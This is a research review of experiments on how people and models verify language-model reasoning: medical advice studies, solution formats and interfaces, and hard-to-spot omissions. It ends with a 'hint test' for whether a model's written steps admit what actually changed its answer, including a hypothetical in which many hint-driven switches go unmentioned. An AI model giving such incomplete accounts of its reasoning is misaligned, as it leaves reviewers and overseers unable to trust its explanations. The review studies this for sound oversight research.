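Professionals might make better use of reasoning because they know enough to check each step. The most favourable result comes from radiology. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each, with scans and a short history. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's advice as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

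Radiologists who saw the step-by-step version were the most accurate. They beat the group without AI by 12.2 percentage points and the group with the plain diagnosis by 7.2, though the 95% interval for the second difference is 0.3 to 14.2. Spitzer and colleagues think accuracy improved because doctors were better able to spot the model's errors.

Their data on errors support this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list of five. When the model's first choice was wrong, doctors who saw the list followed it in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the explanation was sound. Doctors who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time, but those who saw the plain diagnosis did so no more often, at 25.0% to 30.6%. The step-by-step group did better with right diagnoses, following them 91% to 94% of the time, compared with 81% to 90% for the plain version.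 Palod and colleagues found the same pattern when they showed reasoning traces to school-leavers, who accepted more right answers but did not catch more wrong ones.

Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%, and doctors could benefit from that even if they read only the diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the advice was correct, the benefit of the reasoning remained. When they kept only the cases where all three kinds of advice were right or all three were wrong, they found no significant benefit. The second check removes the difference in accuracy more directly, but it also discards many of the cases where advice could have mattered most.

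A study of skin disease suggests the opposite. Orson Xu of Columbia University and colleagues tested nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, with an AI tool that explained its diagnoses in plain language. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's department, reports that persuasive explanations made laypeople more likely to trust the tool whether or not it was right. The effect was much weaker, but still present, in people with clinical training. Clinicians performed best when they saw the prediction without any explanation, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. People often found vague, generic explanations the most convincing.

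The two medical studies differ in design as well as results. The radiologists had a written history that they could compare with the model's steps, and they typed a diagnosis in their own words. The skin study's tool judged photographs, and a description of a rash may add little for a doctor who can see it. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that clinicians who got no explanation still saw the tool's confidence level along with its answer.

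Timing may matter too. In the skin study, people relied more on the AI if they saw its explanation before forming their own view, which suggests asking doctors to commit to a diagnosis before they see the tool's. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research that seems to support the opposite order. In that research, suggestions from diagnostic software improved accuracy when doctors received them early but barely helped once they had a hypothesis. Both findings make sense if early advice has more influence. That influence helps when the advice is right, but a doctor who has not yet formed an opinion is less able to notice when it is wrong.

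## Do numbered or more structured steps help more than plain ones?

A model's reasoning can be presented to a reviewer in many layouts. The model can write a paragraph or a numbered list, start with a plan, or split the problem into smaller questions. Software can colour the numbers, turn the steps into a diagram or reveal them one at a time. Four research groups have compared such layouts, three with human readers and one with language models as raters. One group found a clear benefit from added structure, while the other three found little or no benefit and, in some cases, worse results.

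### Six ways of writing the same solution

Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 solve the same problems in six formats. The plainest was an ordinary chain of thought, which they got by adding "Let's think step by step". In *plan-and-solve*, the model writes a plan and then carries it out. In *least-to-most*, it breaks the problem into smaller questions and answers them in order. For the bakery problem, with the same mistake in the morning sales, a plan-and-solve reply might read:

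> Plan: Find how many rolls the bakery baked, take away the morning sales, then take away the afternoon sales.
> 1. The bakery baked 6 × 24 = 144 rolls.
> 2. It sold three quarters of 144, or 112, in the morning, which left 32.
> 3. It sold 20 more in the afternoon, which left 12.

A least-to-most reply might read:

> 1. How many rolls did the bakery bake? 6 × 24 = 144.
> 2. How many did it sell in the morning? Three quarters of 144 is 112.
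> 3. How many were left at midday? 144 − 112 = 32.
> 4. How many were left at the end of the day? 32 − 20 = 12.

The other formats were *Buffer of Thoughts* (applying a stored template for that type of problem), *self-consistency* (taking the majority answer from several reasoning chains), and a direct request for the answer. Even the replies to the direct request contained steps, so there were no answers without steps for comparison.

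For the error-finding task, each of the 50 participants read one problem in all six formats, in random order. About half of the solutions contained a planted error. In the table, *localization* is the share of people who picked the right step, among those who picked any step in a flawed solution. The last column shows how many people chose each format as most helpful overall (five saw no difference).

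| Format | Localization | False alarms | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 95.5% (21 of 22) | 7.7% (2 of 26) | 11 |
| Least-to-most | 90.5% (19 of 21) | 20.8% (5 of 24) | 11 |
| Self-consistency | 73.2% (30 of 41) | 12.5% (13 of 104) | 0 |
| Direct request | 60.0% (15 of 25) | 12.5% (3 of 24) | 3 |
| Plan-and-solve | 57.1% (12 of 21) | 19.2% (5 of 26) | 13 |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 52.2% (12 of 23) | 17.4% (4 of 23) | 7 |

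Lim and colleagues conclude that plain chains support checking best, but their percentages are based on small counts. The false-alarm rate for least-to-most is 2.7 times the rate for plain chains, which reflects five false alarms versus two. If the judgments were independent, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The researchers also counted "I cannot determine" as a false alarm, so some of these readers may have been unsure rather than mistaken.

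The gap in localization between plain chains and plan-and-solve is harder to attribute to chance. On the same assumption, it would occur about 4 times in 1,000, although six formats make 15 pairs, and at least one pair will often show a large gap by chance. People flagged 92% to 96% of flawed solutions in every format, so the difference was in locating the faulty step. A plan and its execution describe the same work twice, so a reader who notices a wrong result may see more than one place where the error could be. None of the 12 people who found the faulty step in a plan-and-solve solution correctly named the kind of error, compared with 10 of 21 for plain chains.

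The study's design makes even this result uncertain. Each person read the same problem six times, so anyone who had already seen a sound version could use it to check the others. For the problems about facts, the researchers planted errors only in least-to-most and Buffer of Thoughts, so the percentages are based on different mixes of subject matter. Each format also came from its own prompt, which changed the solution's wording and length as well as its structure.

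Participants also saw every format laid out as a list of steps, so the experiment compares kinds of steps. It doesn't test whether a numbered list is easier to check than a paragraph.

### The same steps in a different interface

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, kept the content of solutions fixed and varied the presentation. They analysed results from 125 undergraduates, each of whom used one of four interfaces to judge ten solutions to GSM8K problems. The solutions had four to seven steps.

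All four groups saw step-by-step solutions. The comparison group read theirs as static text. The other three groups had the question and a summary of its key quantities on the left of the screen and the solution on the right, with each quantity in the same colour wherever it appeared. One of these groups read text and moved through the steps with buttons. Another read pseudo-code, a simplified imitation of a computer program. The third saw a diagram in which lines connected each quantity to the ones calculated from it.

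| Interface | Correct verdicts | Localization | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive versions beat static text on verdicts and localization by statistically significant margins. The interactive versions did not differ significantly from each other, and no two groups differed significantly in speed.

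The accuracy figures need careful interpretation because nine of every ten solutions contained an error. Someone who rejected all ten without reading them would have scored 90%, which is better than any group's average. An interface that only made people more suspicious would therefore have looked like an improvement. Each person also saw only one error-free solution, which leaves about 30 judgments per interface for estimating the false alarm rate.

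Localization is better evidence, since a suspicious reader still has to identify which of four to seven steps contains the error. But the statistics contain mistakes. Zhou and colleagues report the same overall test result, H(3) = 13.12 and p = 0.004, for accuracy, localization and time, and three different measurements are very unlikely to produce identical values. One of their follow-up results for localization, U = 300.8, is impossible because U must be a whole number or a half. The percentages may well be right, but the tests need to be rerun.

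Even if the benefit is real, we cannot tell from the experiment which feature produced it, because the summary, colours, side-by-side layout and playback buttons were all introduced together. The pseudo-code version did not reveal its steps one at a time, yet people did about as well with it as with the interactive text. This suggests that the benefit came from the features all three versions shared, which put the facts of the question beside the step that uses them. Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze studies fit this explanation, since people there gained nothing from a list of moves that they had to match to positions in the maze.

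Colour by itself has mixed effects. In *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), models marked the key facts in a question and the matching phrases in the answer, and readers saw both as coloured highlights. Readers with limited time took 47 seconds per answer with the highlights and 62 without them. The highlights made them better at recognizing right answers but also more likely to accept wrong ones.

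The bakery problem suggests how that could happen. Highlighting would link "three quarters" in the question to "three quarters" in step 2, which shows that the model used the right fact. The mistake is in the 112, which the model calculated, so nothing in the question matches it. A reader who sees that the facts match may think the step is correct and move on.

If colour had worked this way for Zhou and colleagues' participants, their scores should have fallen, because nearly all the solutions they saw were wrong. Either another feature outweighed colour's effect, or colour does less harm when people are trying to name a faulty step.

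### Steps that stand on their own

Schröppel tested a format in which each step repeats the context it needs and labels its parts. Step 2 of the bakery solution would look roughly like this:

> Goal: Find how many rolls the bakery sold in the morning.
> Premise (from the question and step 1): The bakery baked 144 rolls and sold three quarters of them.
> Partial result: Three quarters of 144 is 112.

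Readers could click on a part to highlight everything it depended on. If they found a mistake, they could comment on that step, and the model would rewrite the solution from there. Of the 80 people in the final sample, 37 used this format and 43 read ordinary chains of thought. Each person checked four solutions, two of which were wrong, written by Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

On seven-point scales, people rated the labelled steps higher than ordinary chains for ease of use (6.09 vs. 5.69) and usefulness (5.83 vs. 5.43). Both differences were significant, though Schröppel used one-sided tests, which make significance easier to reach. Trust ratings were about the same.

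Reviewers judged 62% of the answers correctly with labelled steps and 68% with ordinary chains. Guessing would give 50%. Each figure has a standard error of about four points, so the results are compatible with anything from a gain in accuracy of about 5 points from labelled steps to a loss of about 17.

However, only 13 of the 37 people who used labelled steps recognized at least one wrong answer, compared with 24 of the 43 who read ordinary chains. If the format made no difference, a gap that large would arise about 6% of the time. Among those who caught a mistake, feedback led to a right answer in 36% of cases with labelled steps and 60% with ordinary chains, but these groups are too small to support a conclusion.

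Schröppel suggests that length cancelled out the benefits, since the labelled solutions were about three times as long. This is plausible, because a person with four problems to check may read a short solution closely and skim a long one. The experiment cannot confirm it, because it did not vary the labels, clickable links and extra text separately.

### Rewriting reasoning as numbered steps

Zhu and colleagues came closest to testing numbering. They took finished solutions from three small open models and had one of those models, Tulu 3.1 8B, rewrite the reasoning as numbered steps without changing the answer. Three commercial models then judged each answer yes or no. The table shows how the rewriting changed v_bal, the balanced score on which guessing earns 0.5. MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects, and TruthfulQA contains questions that models tend to answer confidently but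 wrongly.

| Solutions by | GSM8K | MATH500 | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.047 | +0.012 | +0.037 | +0.022 |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | −0.030 | −0.010 | +0.002 | +0.013 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.017 | +0.030 | +0.013 | −0.014 |

The scores fell for all three models on GSM8K, whose problems most resemble the bakery example. On the other datasets, some scores rose and others fell, all by small amounts.

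Most of the loss on GSM8K came from wrong answers that the raters had already accepted before seeing any reasoning. Among Llama's answers, raters caught 56% of these with the original reasoning and 38% with numbered steps. For OLMo the share fell from 52% to 41%, and for Tulu from 42% to 36%. Readers most need help with these answers, but there were few of them, because Zhu and colleagues sampled 200 questions per benchmark and the models got most of the GSM8K questions right.

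Numbering may not have caused the loss. The researchers also had Tulu rewrite the solutions in a formal style and a more concise one, and both lowered the GSM8K scores for all three models. The concise style lowered them most, by 0.058 to 0.080. When a small model tidies up a solution it didn't write, it may remove the awkward or inconsistent passages that would have revealed an error.

Besides numbering the steps, the rewriter had to put exactly one calculation, claim or deduction in each and add any step that the original had skipped. This could make a solution longer and give raters more places to object.

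The detailed results on competition mathematics are consistent with that. For two of the three models, raters who saw numbered steps rejected more wrong answers and also more right ones. On MMLU, numbering led raters to accept more of both for two of the three models. With OLMo's answers, it raised the share of right answers that raters accepted after first rejecting them from 37% to 51%, but it lowered the share of wrong answers that they still rejected from 84% to 76%. In these cases, numbering mostly changed how willing raters were to accept an answer and hardly changed their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

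It is unclear how far this applies to people. Numbered steps are supposed to keep a person from losing their place in a dense paragraph or forgetting where a value came from. A language model has the whole paragraph available as it answers, so it may gain little from line breaks.

### Why the results differ

The four experiments changed different things under the name of structure.

| Study | What changed | Who judged | Flawed or wrong items |
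|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues | The prompt, and so the whole solution | 50 people | About half |
| Zhou and colleagues | The interface around the same steps | 125 people | Nine in ten |
| Schröppel | The prompt, length and interface | 80 people | Half |
| Zhu and colleagues | The wording, numbering and number of steps | Three models | Half the weight in the score |

Only Zhou and colleagues kept the content the same, and only they found a clear improvement. Structure may help readers when it saves them from searching for the facts a step uses, but not when it only adds text to read. This would explain the results of all three experiments with people, but the explanation relies heavily on one study, which has the most lopsided mix of items.

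To illustrate the effect of that mix with invented numbers, suppose a reader rejects 80% of flawed solutions and accepts 80% of sound ones. A new interface then makes the reader more suspicious, so they reject 90% of flawed solutions but accept only 60% of sound ones.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nine in ten solutions flawed | 80% correct | 87% correct |
| Half of the solutions flawed | 80% correct | 75% correct |

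The same change in behaviour counts as a gain of seven points in one experiment and a loss of five in the other. Zhou and colleagues also found a seven-point improvement for interactive text. Suspicion alone would not explain why localization rose by 13 points with that interface, so some of the benefit is probably real.

The origin of the errors also matters. Lim and colleagues planted the errors in their experiment, and people flagged more than nine in ten flawed solutions. In Schröppel's experiment, the model made the mistakes itself, and fewer than half of the participants caught at least one of the two wrong answers. If planted errors are easier to notice, a layout that helps people find them might help less with mistakes a model makes itself.

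Research on mathematical proofs gives little reason to expect a large benefit from structure. *Comprehending Structured Proofs* (Fuller, Weber and colleagues, 2014) tested a format that the mathematician Uri Leron proposed in 1983. Like Lamport's format, it arranges a proof in levels, with a summary of the main ideas at the top and the details below. Mathematics educators had recommended it for decades, some as if research had shown that it worked, but Fuller and colleagues knew of no experiment that supported this.

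In their larger study, students who had read a structured proof were better at picking out a good summary of it than students who had read an ordinary proof. They did somewhat worse on questions about how particular claims were justified, though most of these differences were not significant. They also did somewhat worse at applying the ideas to examples and to new settings. In interviews, many students complained that the structured proofs "jumped around", so they had to scan different parts of the page to connect the information.

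Fuller and colleagues also describe a test of *e-proofs*, which are closer to Zhou and colleagues' interfaces. The software highlighted logical connections in a proof and explained them on request. Students who used it did no better on a later test than students who read the same proof as plain text. These studies measured understanding, and a reader can understand a proof without finding the mistake in it. Still, a reviewer has to check the justification of particular claims, and structure did not help readers with that.

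### Why people like formats that do not help them

Schröppel's participants found the labelled steps more useful but were no better at judging answers with them. Lim and colleagues similarly report that people preferred planning and decomposition but checked plain chains more accurately.

The preference in Lim and colleagues' study is weaker than that summary suggests. Plan-and-solve got 13 votes for overall helpfulness, and plain chains got 11. Across eight more specific questions, plain chains got 91 votes, plan-and-solve got 87, and least-to-most got 83. People most often chose plain chains as the format that made incorrect steps easiest to detect, which agrees with how they performed. When they rated each format right after reading it, they gave plain chains the highest scores for reliance and ease of understanding.

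People's confidence in judging plan-and-solve reasoning did not match their accuracy. Sixteen people said this format made them most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning, while only 4 chose plain chains. But when people picked a step as the error in a flawed plan-and-solve solution, they were correct only 57% of the time. Participants also said they would be slightly less inclined to verify plan-and-solve reasoning than any other format, although the differences between most formats were small.

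Fuller and colleagues' results suggest an explanation. A plan or summary gives the reader the outline of an argument, and understanding the outline feels like progress. In the bakery solution, the plan to subtract the morning sales and then the afternoon sales is correct, but a reader who agrees with it hasn't checked whether three quarters of 144 is 112. Plans can still be useful for other purposes, since someone learning to solve such problems needs the outline more than the arithmetic.

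Reviewers also rarely get to correct their impressions of a layout. Unless someone tells them which of their verdicts were wrong, they can judge the layout only by how easy it was to use. A layout that led them to miss an error will have seemed easier than one that made them stop and find it.

Zhou and colleagues' participants did best with the diagram, and those who used it also gave the highest ratings for understanding and for finding errors. But participants rated the interactive text highest for studying mathematics and the pseudo-code highest for engagement. The preferred interface therefore depended on the survey question, which is a good reason for developers to measure how many errors people catch.

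### How to test numbering and the position of the answer

No published experiment seems to have isolated the effect of numbering on people who check a model's reasoning. Such an experiment would be simple to design. The researchers would take a set of solutions and show each of them, word for word, in one of these layouts:

- a paragraph
- the same sentences on separate lines
- the same lines with numbers
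- the numbered lines with citations to the steps they use

Comparing layouts that differ in only one feature would separate the effects of line breaks, numbers and citations. Each reader would see a problem only once, and the layouts would rotate so that every solution appeared in all of them. Readers would mark errors by clicking on a sentence, because asking them to type a step number would favour the numbered versions. Half of the answers would be wrong, mostly because of models' own mistakes. The researchers would report separate results for verdicts on right answers, verdicts on wrong answers, how well readers located errors, and time taken.

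The experiment would have to be much larger than those so far. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly this many independent judgments in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the true false-alarm rates for plain chains and least-to-most were the ones Lim and colleagues observed, detecting the difference would take about 110 sound solutions per format. They had 26 and 24. Detecting a rise in false alarms from 8% to 13% would take nearly 600 per format. Detecting a rise in the share of errors caught from 70% to 80% would take about 290 flawed solutions per format. Judgments by the same person tend to resemble each other, so the required numbers would probably be higher.

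For long reasoning traces, a flat list may be the wrong format to test. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes an interface that lets readers switch between a list of single steps and steps grouped into sections. Researchers could use the same design to compare the two.

Researchers should test the effect of the answer's position in a separate experiment. Asking a model to answer first would change its reasoning and might change its answer, so they should let it reason first and then move the finished answer to the top of the page for some readers. Any difference in the readers' verdicts would then come from the order of reading.

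Stating the answer before the steps could make checking easier or harder. A reader who already knows that the bakery solution ends in 12 may read step 2 as leading there and not question it. But knowing the answer can also make an argument easier to follow. Dee-Lucas and Larkin (1990), in *Organization and Comprehensibility in Scientific Proofs*, ran three experiments with 70 undergraduates and found that texts were harder to understand when the proof came before the principle it established. That is the closest existing test, but it measured comprehension, and readers may also accept a text more readily when it is easier to follow.

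A third group of readers could work out their own answer before seeing the model's, the order the skin-disease study favoured. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) cites earlier findings that also support this order, but in its own experiment the benefit seemed to disappear when the explanation argued directly against the person's choice. People then followed wrong advice about as often as those given an ordinary one-sided explanation. The researchers suspect that the explanations were more persuasive because they addressed the choice the person had just made. An experiment on answer position should therefore show every group the same reasoning, whatever the reader has already decided.

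## Which errors do reviewers miss even when they see the steps?

Lim and colleagues planted only wrong calculations and false premises in their flawed solutions, so every flawed solution contained a faulty line. Participants could choose "missing reasoning step" as the type of error, but it was never the correct answer. Reviewers do much worse when the error is something the model left out.

### Omissions, contradictions and invented details

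*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of error. Each of 800 American crowdworkers saw a picture, a short description of a social situation, and a model's reasoning about whether someone had acted wrongly, ending in a verdict. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the model from 1 to 7.

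The researchers started with clean reasoning that a model and two people had checked. To create an omission, they deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on and edited the surrounding text to hide the gap. To create a contradiction, they reversed the main claim of one sentence so that it contradicted another. To create an invented detail, they added something plausible that neither the picture nor the description supported.

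| Reasoning | Flagged as containing an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Even 39.4% probably overstates how many people noticed the omission, because some readers also object to reasoning that has nothing wrong with it. Suppose that readers raise false alarms at the same 15.5% rate whatever they read, and that a share x of them notice the planted error. Then:

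share flagged = 0.155 + 0.845x

The estimates are about 28% for omissions, 63% for contradictions and 60% for invented details. They are rough because people did not have to point to the error.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that a single yes-or-no question measures fairly light reading. Reviewers who had to go through the reasoning line by line might catch more errors. But planted errors may be easier to spot than the errors of a model whose training has made its wrong answers more convincing.

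People who missed an error rated the verdict and the model almost as highly as people who had read clean reasoning. For omissions, 27.5% of participants both missed the error and gave a rating of 5 or more for agreement or trust, compared with 14.5% for contradictions and 13.0% for invented details. On these figures, omissions are worse mainly because more people miss them, since 39% to 47% of those who missed an error gave a high rating for each kind of error. However, the paper's appendix gives 35% to 42% for omissions, which contradicts the 27.5% figure and would make omissions worse still.

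### When the reader agrees with the verdict

Agreement and trust were strongly correlated (0.82), and both were lower among people who reported an error (correlations of −0.29 for agreement and −0.45 for trust). These correlations do not establish causation. Everyone answered the question about errors first, so people who reported one may have lowered their other ratings to match.

The experiment's design gives better evidence because each situation appeared with a correct verdict for one reader and an incorrect one for another, according to the dataset's labels.

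| Reasoning | Flagged, correct verdict | Flagged, incorrect verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

People flagged clean reasoning that led to an incorrect verdict almost as often as they flagged a real omission in reasoning that led to a correct one. Park and colleagues interpret this kind of pattern as a sign that readers overlook flawed reasoning when they like the outcome. That may be true, but a reader who rejects a verdict also has good reason to suspect the steps, since valid steps from true premises cannot lead to a false conclusion. The "clean" reasoning had passed checks for three kinds of error but could still contain a moral premise that the reader disputed.

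Moral questions also have no agreed answer. Here, a verdict counts as "correct" if it matches the consensus of the people who labelled the dataset. Someone checking the bakery problem can redo the sum whether or not they like the result, so the answer may have less influence on how they read the steps.

### Confident wording

Park and colleagues also varied the tone by using words such as "might", "likely" or "definitely". Readers flagged 50.4% of chains with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. Their agreement and trust hardly changed. In Sun and colleagues' study of factual questions, by contrast, a closing sentence about confidence changed how many answers people accepted.

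The researchers conclude that a confident tone reduces scrutiny. However, the three rates average 46%, close to the average for all four kinds of reasoning (48%) and well below the average for the three flawed kinds (58%). They therefore seem to include false alarms on clean chains. Confident wording may make people less likely to object to anything, although the drop was largest for omissions.

Tone could still help reviewers if it reflected how likely the model was to be right. *What large language models know and what people think they know* uses explanations matched to the model's confidence in this way.

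### Why a missing step is hard to see

An omission doesn't give the reader a particular sentence to object to, as a contradiction or an invented detail does, so the reader has to know what should be there and notice that it's missing. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, gives the same reason why omissions may be particularly hard for clinicians to find. Readers may also fill in a missing step themselves and assume, often correctly, that the writer thought it too obvious to mention.

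A numbered list may make this worse. Here is a bakery solution with the arithmetic corrected and one step missing:

> 1. The bakery baked 6 × 24 = 144 rolls.
> 2. In the morning it sold three quarters of 144, which is 108.
> 3. That left 144 − 108 = 36 rolls.

Every line is true and follows from what came before, but the model left out the 20 rolls sold in the afternoon. The answer should be 16. The steps are still numbered 1 to 3 without a gap, because only the written steps are numbered. A reviewer who checks each line will approve the solution unless they also check that it uses every fact in the question. Park and colleagues did not vary the numbering, so nobody has measured whether numbered steps make readers more likely to miss omissions.

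Readers who see all the steps still disagree about which ones matter. Lim and colleagues asked participants which step led most directly to the answer. Agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the six formats, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Readers who disagree about this probably also disagree about what a complete solution must contain.

Zhou and colleagues included missing steps among the nine kinds of error in their arithmetic solutions. The examples below are illustrations and use the bakery problem where it fits.

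| Kind of error | Example | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Three quarters of 144 is 112 | The line itself |
| Counting | Monday to Friday is four days | The line itself |
| Unit conversion | 144 rolls make 14 dozen | The line itself |
| Formula confusion | Using the perimeter formula for an area | Knowing the right formula |
| Contradictory step | 144 rolls in step 1, 154 in step 3 | Another step |
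| Context value | 5 trays instead of 6 | The question |
| Operator | Adding the afternoon sales | The question |
| Hallucination | The bakery gave away 10 rolls | The question |
| Missing step | The afternoon sales never appear | The question, but no line sends the reader there |

The interactive interfaces improved accuracy overall, but the differences between interfaces were not statistically significant for any single kind of error. Zhou and colleagues infer that the benefit extends across different kinds of error. However, only about 31 people used each interface, and each person judged only one solution with each kind of error, so the tests could have detected only large differences. An interface might help people find wrong sums but not missing steps, and this experiment would probably not have shown it.

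### How common are omissions?

To see which errors occur naturally, Park and colleagues collected unedited reasoning from six models that can read images, and had GPT-5.2 label the errors. Omissions were the most common kind, but how often they occur is less clear. They report omissions in roughly 56% to 68% of chains, but errors of any kind in only 23% of GPT-5.2's own chains. The higher figures may be shares of the errors found, not of all chains. The labelling instructions also produced false alarms on 20% of clean chains, so many of the reported errors may not be real. However, two people who reviewed a sample agreed with 92% of the labels.

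*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors.

Not every omission is a mistake, though. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 drafts found six omissions and one invented detail. When six physicians wrote notes for the same six cases by hand, 21 of their 36 notes left out the same item. A detail that most doctors skip may not matter much, so how many omissions an auditor counts depends on what they expect a note to contain.

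### Models miss omissions too

Park and colleagues gave the same flawed chains to the six models. The models caught 70% to 94% of contradictions and 50% to 88% of invented details, but only 30% to 68% of omissions. Their judgments of omissions were also unstable. In five repeated runs on a smaller set, the models caught contradictions every time but omissions in only 28.4% of runs. They missed more than half of the omissions all five times.

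The wording of the instructions made a large difference:

| Instruction to the model | Clean chains flagged | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Invented details caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look for a factual or logical error | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| Look for three defined kinds of error | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Check especially for a missing premise | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

Under the general instruction, the models flagged omissions only 11 percentage points more often than clean chains. Defining the three kinds of error widened that gap to 59 points. When directed to look for missing premises, the models caught a few more omissions but also flagged half of the clean chains. The human participants had answered the general question, so they might also have done better with definitions, but Park and colleagues did not test this.

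Models have trouble spotting omissions even when they can see the original text. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with some lines removed, and told them to list the missing lines. The best average score was 71 out of 100, on a measure that penalizes both missed lines and false reports. When the task was to find inserted lines instead, all three models tested scored at least 86. The researchers suspect that *attention*, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier text, has nothing to pick out where text is absent. Putting a placeholder in each gap raised scores by 35.7% on average, which supports that explanation.

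Fox and colleagues found a similar weakness in models that check clinical notes against a transcript of the consultation. They compared each model's scores for a sound note and a flawed copy, so guessing would rank the pair correctly half the time. The models ranked 79% to 94% of pairs correctly when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Rewording the prompt or polling the model several times did not make omission detection usable. Having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note did help, since the model then had specific facts to check for. The more sensitive of two versions of this method caught 36.9% of notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2% of sound ones.

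Park and colleagues suggest that people and models miss omissions for the same reason. Fox and colleagues cite counterevidence from an earlier experiment, in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors. Doctors may know what such a message needs to contain, while crowdworkers have no comparable checklist for a moral argument. But the physicians caught only a quarter to a third of either kind of error, so expertise did not make them reliable reviewers.

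In the audit of emergency department drafts, the only invented detail was a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. This is only one error, but it suggests that reviewers who are less sure of what should be there can miss even a fabrication.

### Long records

The chains in these experiments were short enough to read in full, but programs that carry out tasks on the web produce much longer records of their actions and reasons. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues ran three studies of such records, each with 12 employees of a large technology company (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026).

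One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the program could not find the youth price and estimated it, but only three participants noticed. Only two noticed that it assumed the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. These faults resemble omissions, because each calculation could be correct while the result depended on a choice the reader did not know about.

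In the second study, people who accepted wrong answers often said the process had seemed reasonable. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers when a flowchart summarized the process and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the program's assumptions. The study tested each design on different tasks, so the tasks may account for some of this gap.

The third study balanced the tasks and built the list into a fuller interface, with links to the evidence. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with this interface and 73% with the ordinary record, a difference of two judgments out of 48. They found errors faster with the new interface, but when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary record. Many checked what was easy to check, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. One participant said,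 "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

A checklist therefore helped people less than it helped Fox and colleagues' models. One reason may be that the researchers based the people's checklist on the program's own account, so a requirement wrongly recorded as met got a green check mark. Fox and colleagues drew their checklist from the transcript, which did not depend on the note under review.

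Readers of long reasoning traces look in different places. *When the Chain Breaks* surveyed nine experienced users who examined a flawed trace. One first checked whether the plan made sense, another looked for key assumptions and results, and a third watched for repetition as a sign of trouble. Several lost track of how premises led to conclusions when the model corrected itself or changed direction. The survey did not measure which errors they missed, but a reader who checks only the plan will miss a mistake in carrying it out.

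None of these experiments placed the same error at different points in a solution, so they cannot show whether people miss more errors near the end. They also provide little evidence about fatigue. Zhou and colleagues expected long sessions to reduce accuracy, so they limited each person to ten solutions, or about 20 to 30 minutes of work. Someone who reviews a model's answers all day may miss more than their participants did.

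## Do models state what influenced their answers?

A reviewer who finds every error in a model's steps still doesn't know what led the model to its answer. Nobody has a full record of a model's reasons to compare with the steps it writes, so researchers add something to the prompt that changes the answer, then check whether the steps mention it.

### The hint test

Suppose the bakery question is multiple choice, with the options (A) 12, (B) 16, (C) 36 and (D) 88. The test has four steps:

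1. Ask the question and record the answer. Here the model correctly picks B.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A."
3. Keep the case if the model switches to A. Discard it if the model stays with B or moves to C or D.
4. Check whether the reasoning from the second run mentions the professor.

The hint normally points to a wrong answer, so that better reasoning is unlikely to explain the switch. The result is a simple fraction:

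mention rate = switches to the hinted answer that mention the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

In a hypothetical test, a researcher adds hints to 500 questions. The model keeps its answer on 340, switches to the hinted option on 120 and to another option on 40. Its reasoning mentions the hint in 78 of the 120 switches to the hinted option (65%). It doesn't mention the hint in the other 42, which are 8.4% of all 500 questions.

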